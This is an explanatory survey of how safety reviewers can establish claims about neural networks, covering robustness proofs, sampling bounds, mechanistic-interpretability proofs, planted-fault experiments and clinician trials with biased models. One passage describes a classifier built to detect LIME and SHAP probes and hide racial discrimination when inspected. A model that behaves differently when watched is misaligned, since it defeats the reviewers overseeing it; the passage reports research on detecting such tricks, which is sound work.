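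Because of the same asymmetry, a counterfactual can be valuable to a safety reviewer even where Günther and colleagues classify it as uninformative. A counterfactual found by a search shows the network's decision at one more input. That does not reduce the Rademacher complexity, because a random sample will almost never include that exact input. But one well-chosen input can refute a claim about all inputs. A claim about the failure rate is harder to refute, because one failure is compatible with a rate of one in a million. To refute it, the engineer would need to know how often inputs like (0.92, 0.07) occur on real roads.

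A reviewer can also confirm a refutation without trusting the method that suggested it. If an attribution map highlights a watermark, the reviewer can remove the watermark and rerun the network on the otherwise unchanged X-ray. A different diagnosis establishes that the original depended on the watermark, even if the map was right by luck. If the map highlights only the lung, no single rerun can confirm that the network never relies on features it shouldn't, because the reviewer would have to test every other feature on every X-ray.

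## Extending local results to the whole network by proof and by sampling

If a reviewer knows the maximum slope of the original braking monitor's score, its decision at one input can guarantee its decisions at nearby inputs. With a score of 0.8 at (0.6, 0.4) and a slope of at most 2.24, the monitor is guaranteed to brake at every permitted input less than about 0.36 away. A network is locally robust at an input if it makes the same decision everywhere within a stated distance of that input, so a proof of local robustness establishes a neighbourhood claim.

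The flawed monitor has the same score and gradient at (0.6, 0.4), but its slope has no such limit, because its score drops from about 1.7 to −1 at the edge of the faulty square. Someone has to derive the limit from the weights for the whole region. Formal verification software does this kind of work. The simplest version takes a box of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can have. For closing speeds from 0.5 to 0.7 and distances from 0.3 to 0.5, the original monitor's score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so the monitor brakes throughout the box.

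In a deep network, the calculated ranges tend to become too wide because the method ignores that neurons in one layer depend on the same inputs. If the final range includes zero, the proof fails, even though the network may be robust. Exact answers are possible for networks built from piecewise linear functions, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that practical tools often use approximate bounds to save time.

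### Explanations that come with a proof

The same software can produce explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Unlike an anchor with 95% precision, it has no exceptions. At (0.6, 0.4), the closing speed alone is an abductive explanation, because with the speed fixed at 0.6 the score is $1.2 - x_2$, which is at least 0.2. The distance alone is not, because the monitor stays silent at (0.1, 0.4).

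Requiring a decision to hold "whatever values" the other words take is usually too strict for a network that classifies text, because almost any review changes its meaning if all those words can vary freely. Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, therefore lets them vary only within a bounded set. One such set is a box around each word's 25 nearest neighbours in the space of numerical vectors that represent words. An Optimal Robust Explanation is the set of words that guarantees the decision under these variations with the lowest penalty for the words it includes. Falconmore finds it with the verification tools Marabou and Neurify, and uses the same method to repair anchors by adding the fewest words that make them robust. The networks in these experiments read 25 to 100 words. The explanations grow as the permitted variation increases, and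 for some settings the software reached its two-hour time limit.

Such a proof shows that the explanation is correct, but the explanation still covers only a small part of the input space. Because the faulty square begins at 0.90, fixing the closing speed at 0.6 guarantees braking in the flawed monitor as well, so both monitors have the same certified explanation. It applies only to inputs with a closing speed of exactly 0.6, which form a line with no area. A certified range would be more useful. A closing speed between 0.55 and 0.75, for example, guarantees braking in both monitors and covers a fifth of uniformly distributed inputs.

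### Covering the input space

If certified regions together cover every permitted input, they prove a claim about all inputs. With two inputs, 100 boxes of side 0.1 cover the whole space. The flawed monitor's faulty square lies inside one of them, so verification would fail there and reveal the fault. With ten inputs, the same side length requires $10^{10}$ boxes, which would take about 317 years of computing at one second per proof. A large cluster could still finish that. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels would require $10^{784}$ boxes, too many for any cluster to check.

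These counts assume boxes of a fixed size, but a verifier can use much larger ones where the network's behaviour is simple. For the original monitor, one line of algebra proves that it brakes at every closing speed above 0.5. Software can start with a large region and subdivide it only where the proof fails, and engineers have verified small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance over large parts of their input space. The difficulty of verification depends less on the number of inputs than on how complicated the network's behaviour is, but networks that process images or text usually have both many inputs and complicated behaviour.

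A covering argument also needs a specification of what the network should do. Local robustness only establishes that the decision stays the same within a region, even if that decision is wrong. The decision also has to change somewhere, as it does inside ten of the 100 boxes for the original monitor, because a monitor that never changed its decision would be useless. The rule "brake at closing speeds above 0.5" is easy to write as a formula and check, but nobody has a formula for which X-rays show a tumour.

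### Random trials

Testing on random inputs avoids the growth in the number of boxes, because the number of trials needed does not depend on the number of input features. It depends on how rare the failures are. The faulty square contains 0.25% of uniformly distributed inputs, so the probability that 100 random decisions all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.0025)^{100} \approx 0.78$$

A reviewer needs 1,197 random decisions for a 95% chance of hitting the square at least once. In general, a network with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

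$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After $n$ trials without a failure, the reviewer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A thousand such trials give a bound of 0.3%. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

The bound is valid only if the trials come from the operating conditions, are independent, and have outcomes that somebody can judge correctly. Consecutive frames from one drive, for example, are not independent. If objects that are very close and approaching very fast make up one in 100,000 of the situations on real roads, the reviewer needs about 300,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing one. Sampling cannot establish very low rates in practice. To support the example claim from Buhl and colleagues, a yearly probability below one in ten million, a developer would need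 some 30 million independent years of operation without such an event.

Explaining the thousand decisions would not tighten the bound, which depends only on the number of trials and the number of failures. An engineer might instead use explanations to decide what to test next. This can be a very good way to find faults, but inputs chosen because they look suspicious are not a random sample, so the engineer cannot add them to $n$ if they reveal no faults.

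Sampling can bound how often a network's decisions depend on a particular feature. Suppose a reviewer takes 1,000 random X-rays with watermarks, removes each watermark and reruns the network, and no diagnosis changes. The reviewer can then be 95% confident that removing the watermark would change the diagnosis in fewer than 0.3% of such X-rays. This bound is useful if X-rays from another hospital may lack the watermark, but it doesn't limit how often the network misses tumours for other reasons.

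Decisions that investigators examine because they failed are even further from a random sample. If investigators explain 50 collisions and trace 40 of them to the faulty square, they have good evidence that repairing the square would have prevented most of those collisions. They still don't know how often the monitor fails, because they only examined failures. They can estimate that rate from the number of failures and the total number of decisions, without using the explanations. The repair changes the monitor's weights, so its earlier record no longer applies directly.

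### Combining verified regions with operating conditions

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use local robustness and operating experience together in one safety case. They state that evidence of local robustness is insufficient by itself to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system. Their main claim concerns the probability of failure on a random demand,

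$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_{f(x) \ne y(x)}\; O_p(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's decision, $y(x)$ the correct one, and $O_p(x)$ the probability that operation produces the input $x$.

The argument begins with a set of inputs on which the network is correct. For each input, software has proved that the decision stays the same throughout a surrounding region. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the next input falls outside all these regions. If the decision is correct throughout every region, the network can fail only outside them, so its failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. But the software may contain a bug, or a region may include an input whose correct label is different. The assessor therefore states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$.

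Operating experience then raises this confidence. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor would have to specify a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only the partial statement about $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$, and assumes whichever compatible distribution gives the worst result. Suppose the required failure rate is $r$, which is larger than $\varepsilon$. The worst distribution puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $r$. After $n$ demands without a failure, the confidence that the requirement is met is at least

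$$\frac{\theta (1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta (1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-r)^n}$$

With $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 10^{-3}$, 1,000 failure-free demands raise confidence from 90% to 95.7%. The $3/n$ rule would need about 3,000 failure-free trials to support a requirement of $10^{-3}$ at 95% confidence, although that 95% is not a Bayesian probability about the failure rate.

The saving depends on a very small $\varepsilon$, the probability that an input falls outside the verified regions. For ten uniformly distributed inputs, a million verified boxes of side 0.1 cover only 0.01% of the space, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.9999 and the proofs contribute almost nothing. Real inputs cluster, so the coverage may be far better, but the developer has to estimate it by sampling. If about 30,000 random inputs all fall inside the regions, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than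 one input in 10,000 falls outside. This check doesn't need correct answers for those inputs, so it can take less work than testing the decisions themselves.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verification step with a uniform distribution over a single input and leave case studies to later work. The open problems they list include changes in the operating conditions, dependence between successive demands, and how an assessor should arrive at $\theta$. They also suggest measuring how often, under operating conditions, an explanation agrees with the one a person would give. A network could score well on this measure of agreement and still fail too often.

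### Proofs built from the network's mechanism

Neither random testing nor a grid of boxes uses an understanding of how the network works. For the original monitor, knowing the formula replaced 100 separate proofs with one line of algebra. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it implements. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing that algorithm can shorten a proof about the whole network.

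Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and about 8,300 weights. An attention head, the component that decides how much weight each position in the sequence receives, gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it. The network then copies the number that received the most weight. There are only $64^4$ possible sequences, about 17 million, so the researchers could run every one and compare their proofs with the true accuracy.

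A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. For (12, 40, 7, 31), it checks sequences made of 40 (the largest number), 31 (the last number), and either 12 or 7. Attention forms a weighted average, so if the network answers all these simpler sequences correctly, it must also answer the original correctly. Even shorter proofs bound parts of the calculation separately, assuming the worst for each part. The table gives average results for several of the 102 strategies Gross and colleagues tried.

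| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound several parts of the calculation separately | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for variables shared between the parts | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct input-to-output path | About 2 million | 61.0% |
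| The same, with a cruder bound on the errors of simplification | About 4 million | 0.0003% |

Understanding the network therefore cut the computation needed for the proof in the second row by a factor of about four million, while lowering the bound by less than five percentage points. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was also tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. This is good evidence that a faithful description of a mechanism can support a claim about a whole network, which no collection of uncertified explanations could do for the braking monitors.

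The bounds are weak evidence of safety. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows failures on up to 4.7% of inputs, almost nineteen times the share in the faulty square. Random testing can put the failure rate below 4.7% with 95% confidence after 63 trials without a failure, and with 99.9999% confidence after 288. The proof removes the remaining chance of error, but it assumes a distribution of inputs, as the trials do. Proofs would have a clear advantage for claims about all inputs or for failure rates too low to test, but these bounds are far from such rates.

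The last row of the table shows why shorter proofs guarantee so much less. A simplified description leaves small errors in each part of the network. These errors mostly cancel or stay small, but unless a proof shows why, it has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

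### From small networks to language models

Gross and colleagues' transformers lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that most networks contain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a layer of 512 such neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on every input. Their bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, compared with actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05. Any bound below 1 confirms that the interpretation captures something real, but a bound ten or more times the true error would be a poor basis for a safety margin. The network also has only 3,481 possible inputs, so running all of them would measure its accuracy directly.

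In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups. They found that a more detailed account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

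In all these studies people had to write the proofs for each type of network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a procedure that could automate this, and tries it on a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. If the description is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ in one layer, the error in the next is at most

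$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $K_l$ limits how much layer $l$ can magnify a difference and $t_l$ is the new error that arises in that layer. With $K_l = 2$, an initial error can grow a thousandfold over ten layers. The procedure gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of neurons, but for the whole story-writing model the bound is vacuous.

Researchers who want guarantees about the internals of larger networks have therefore returned to proving properties only near particular inputs. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits, small parts of an image classifier that reproduce the whole network's output when the rest is held constant. The usual method tests candidate circuits on sample inputs and takes about 0.3 seconds or less. When they checked the resulting circuits with a verifier, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, matched the network throughout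 a small region around those inputs. When they used the verifier during the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger, but each search took 3 to 50 minutes.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two attention heads in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Earlier researchers had labelled both heads as detectors of repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's main focus stays the same when the vectors representing the words change slightly. At the smallest change, they succeeded for one head on all 60 sentences and for the other on only one. Two heads with the same label thus differed greatly in what could be proved about them, although a failed proof does not establish that the second head's focus shifts.

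These neighbourhoods are tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes two to four times as large as the smallest neighbourhood reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different word, so the region contains no other sentence that a user could type. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input, whereas an extensive search for violations found none in 90.9% of cases. For results that span several layers, they also estimate part of the error by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, so those certificates are only as reliable as that estimate.

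In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied neighbourhoods of sentences made by replacing words with synonyms. They tested sparse autoencoders, which translate a layer's activations into a short list of features that researchers can label. In the middle of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after such replacements, even when the autoencoder had been trained to be easier to verify. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the sentences in which a single word was replaced. The verifier could not track the sentences through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed the set of possible activations separately at each layer. Their guarantee holds for that set, but they have not yet proved that it contains every activation the earlier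 layers can produce from the synonyms.

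## Experiments with deliberately faulty models and human reviewers

Developers rarely have proofs of this kind for a network they want to deploy, so reviewers mostly use explanations to look for faults. In one famous success, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, after a map of the important pixels highlighted it. But we can't tell from one success how often reviewers miss such a fault, or how often a map highlights a watermark that the network ignores. To measure either, researchers need networks whose faults they already know, so they plant the faults themselves.

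### Planting a fault

*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on three image tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. For the hand X-rays, the researchers pasted a hospital's initials, "MGH", onto every training image of a child in the pre-puberty class. A network trained on these images can identify that class by detecting the tag. In other versions, the researchers planted vertical stripes or a blurred background, which a person is unlikely to notice.

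Contaminated training data does not guarantee that the network uses the tag, so they measured its reliance. For a planted feature $c$ that marks class $j$, the spurious score is

$$SC = \Pr\bigl[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\bigr]$$

where $x + c$ is the image $x$ with the feature added. It is the probability that adding the tag switches the network's answer to the class that the tag marks. They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

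A reviewer who already suspects the tag can run this test without any explanation, so explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody has thought of.

### Attribution maps of faulty and sound networks

The experiments covered feature attribution, concept activation and the ranking of training examples. For feature attribution, Adebayo and colleagues used plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. They compared maps using a standard index of visual similarity. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the planted feature.

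| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the image: faulty network's map and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Blur in the image: faulty network's map and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| No tag in the image: faulty network's map and sound network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag in the image: sound network's map and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

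If the image contains the tag, the faulty network's map mostly highlights it, but the maps do not reveal the blur. The last row shows the false-alarm measure, and its values are uncomfortably close to those in the first row. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map for a sound network (0.76) than for a faulty one (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag that the network used, but it was also worst for false alarms.

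The third row simulates a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then give no sign of the fault. The numbers support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differ between the two networks. For the other methods, the maps are only weakly similar. The fault could explain this, but so could separate training, since any two separately trained networks produce somewhat different maps. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how similar the maps of two sound networks are.

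### Concepts and training examples

The concept method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the faulty networks' reliance on it, with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. It was less reliable for the blur, even when the blur was included as a concept. When the planted feature was not among the concepts, the scores for the anatomical regions were statistically indistinguishable between faulty and sound networks, so TCAV did not reveal the fault unless the user already suspected the feature. An automated variant called ACE cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, but in their test it isolated the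 tag in only a quarter of the images.

Influence functions rank the training images by how strongly each affected the network's error on the image under review. For a tagged X-ray, the top-ranked training images of a faulty network included more tagged ones, which could alert a reviewer who had picked a tagged X-ray. A common quality measure for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the image under review. This share was higher when the network was faulty, so a reviewer who relied on it would have trusted the worse network more.

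### Two hundred reviewers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers explicitly warned only one of two groups about possible spurious features. The median ratings follow.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
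|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues stress that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject it conclusively, but the ratings suggest that explanations still had some effect. Unwarned participants gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The sound network kept its median of 4 with SmoothGrad or TCAV, so these two apparently made people hesitate over the faulty network in particular, although a median of 3 would hardly have stopped a deployment. The ranked training examples lowered the ratings of both networks equally.

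### A program in place of the reviewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a trained classifier instead of a human reviewer. Their networks identified simple computer-generated shapes, and the planted feature was a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each feature they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind, labelled as faulty or sound, then tested whether it could correctly label explanations of the remaining 60. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

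The idea comes from information theory. With a perfect classifier, the average error $\ell$, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and sound networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of perfect for this formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

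| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the three-dimensional scenes, the classifier could detect a faulty network from an integrated-gradients map even when the image lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Its accuracy in these cases was at least 98%, although a person would see nothing unusual in the maps.

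Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index used in the earlier study. In a test with artificial explanations, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while a perfect explanation scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so scores seem to depend heavily on the images and on how the maps are prepared. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the ratings by 200 people.

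The two findings are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person who looks at some explanations notices a fault, while Cardozo and colleagues used a classifier to test whether the explanations contain any trace of it. That classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the fault it was meant to detect, although the paper's title calls the spurious correlations "unknown". A reviewer who could build those 70 networks would already suspect the fault and could test for it directly by adding the feature to some images. The approach would help with unforeseen faults if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise a network that relies on something else, but the published scores come from classifiers trained and tested on the same feature.

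### Maps that depend more on the image than on the network

The false alarms had a precedent in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change beyond recognition. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same after the upper layers were randomized, because they mostly trace the edges in the picture. The check takes minutes and gives grounds to reject a method that fails it, but passing is only weak evidence that a method is reliable.

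Newer experiments suggest that the problem extends well beyond guided backpropagation. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped to predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half the images of each animal, so it was useless for prediction. In the third, no images had a watermark. The networks trained under the first condition clearly used the watermark, because their score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative.

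Clark and colleagues then computed five kinds of attribution map for the same test images with and without the watermark. One kind used the method that had revealed the horse watermark, with the same settings. When the watermark was present, pixels in that area received about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been informative or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

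The maps can be partly defended. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the images had a watermark (0.87) than when none did (0.90), so the watermark must have affected their outputs. A map that highlights it may therefore be faithful to what the network computed on that image, but still wrongly suggest that the network learned a shortcut from its training data. This defence can't easily explain what happened when Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that 1 stood for black instead of white. The pictures and the networks' performance were essentially unchanged, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than before the watermark was added.

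Reviewers should also run the same explanation method on a network known to be sound. If that network's map highlights the watermark too, the highlight is weak evidence that the faulty network relies on it. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes a similar check for text, which inserts an irrelevant word such as "peach" into nearly all test sentences of one class after training. The network cannot have learned any link between the word and the class, so an explanation that presents "peach" as evidence for the class is misleading.

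### Models built to pass inspection

Developers can also exploit the weaknesses of explanation methods. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by querying it on artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these inputs and built it into a classifier. The classifier discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless feature whenever the detector flagged an input as artificial. LIME and SHAP then wrongly attributed its decisions about real people to the harmless feature.

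A developer who wants approval has a motive for such a trick. The reviewer can guard against it by examining the model's decisions on real records, since a model that behaved harmlessly there would no longer discriminate in practice. This is again a test of outputs, and the reviewer needs to suspect racial discrimination to run it but doesn't need an explanation of the model's decisions.

### Pooling explanations to find a pattern

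Looking at maps one by one is a poor way to find something unexpected, and some researchers have tried to summarise many explanations automatically. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for networks that recognise sounds. They paired each of five target sounds with a second sound that often accompanies it in real recordings, such as applause with laughter. They then trained one network on clips containing both sounds and another on clips without the second sound.

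The software looks for shortcuts without being told which one to find. It silences short segments of a clip to find which ones affect the decision, and keeps only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining fragments. A text model extracts recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and a concept counts only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

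Four of the five networks trained on paired sounds had learned the shortcut, judging by their recall on clips without the second sound. Recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for the network that was meant to recognise liquids but relied on female speech. The software identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, it produced only "continuous sound", which might or might not help a reviewer identify the wind.

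This is the most encouraging result for explanations as a means of discovery, because the summary identified faults without a hint. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. No laughter or speech appeared in the summaries for the clean networks, but the clips for those networks apparently contained none. The dog recognition network is a better control, because it was trained on clips with a ticking clock but did not learn to rely on it. Its summary contained no reference to a clock. This is a single case, and given what Clark and colleagues found for images, many more would be worth testing. The summaries also contained odd descriptions, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, which a reviewer would have to investigate and dismiss.

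Pooling works less well when few examples lack the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a method that clusters attribution maps to separate images on which a network uses a valid strategy from those on which it uses a shortcut. The method worked poorly with complex features and with datasets in which nearly every image of a class had the spurious feature. They found explanations more useful for repairing networks. Correction methods that use explanations generally outperformed those that don't, and the most consistent of these added counterfactual images to the training data.

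A statistical screen can shorten a reviewer's list of suspicious words, whether the list came from explanations or elsewhere. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screen for text classifiers that uses training examples which contain a suspicious word but don't have the label it usually accompanies. For the classifier that associated "Posting" with atheism, these would be the posts about Christianity that contain "Posting". If the classifier labels them as atheist significantly more often than it does other posts about Christianity, the word stays on the list, and the reviewer goes on to test altered versions of the text.

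### Clinicians who receive biased advice

Hospital clinicians read an explanation while diagnosing a single patient, usually with little time. Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that participants read real case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

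Each participant saw two cases without AI advice, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the participants also received a heat map of the regions on which the model had based its advice. With the biased models, these maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without AI advice, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

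| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the advice was biased, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the heat maps, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without any AI. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. In the example of the older patients, they would have had to infer from a few highlighted bones that the model was estimating age.

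Whether such a system helps on balance depends on how often its advice is biased. Taking the estimates at face value, advice with heat maps does more good than harm if less than about a third of it comes from biased models. Without heat maps, the limit is about a fifth. The intervals are wide, so the difference between these limits could be due to chance, but a hospital still needs to know how often the advice it receives will be biased before it can apply the results of a trial.

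Other studies have also found little or no gain from adding heat maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* classifies only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covers, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people without clinical expertise found counterfactual explanations clearer, more satisfying and more trustworthy than LIME or heat maps. These ratings are weak evidence about safety, since people can also trust a faulty model.

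When a study reports a benefit, it matters whether any of the AI's advice was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes clinicians more willing to agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no content. The result does not show that clinicians could recognise bad advice.

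Outside medicine, explanations have sometimes worsened people's judgments of models. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 online participants predicted an image classifier's decisions after a training phase. Those who received uninformative explanations during training did worse than those who received none. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 participants in three groups judged a discriminatory model from explanations with more or less additional material, such as accuracy statistics. According to the paper, the additions led people to support the model without good reason, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people.

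### The dispute over post-hoc explanations in medicine

Results like these have led some medical researchers to advise against post-hoc explanations altogether. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called them a "false hope", and Babic and colleagues called them "fool's gold". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the critics' reasoning before replying to it. The critics argue that a post-hoc method only approximates what the model computed, so the clinician gets a plausible story and mistakes it for understanding. They also argue that even a faithful account of how the model reached its diagnosis would not show that the diagnosis is right, and that in some experiments explanations made people more inclined to accept automated advice uncritically.

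Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, and we rely on them anyway. They think it matters more whether explanations help. Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's prediction alone. With heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They accept that explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations, and suggest countermeasures against overreliance, such as making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

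Critics and defenders of explanations are largely discussing different uses. The critics are right that explanations are an unreliable check on the model. In the planted-fault experiments, reviewers who had not been warned did not reject faulty networks, and maps of sound networks raised false alarms. The defenders have in mind a clinician with a particular patient, for whom a map can be useful because it draws attention to a suspicious spot on the X-ray that the clinician can then examine. Whether the map is faithful to the network matters less for that purpose.

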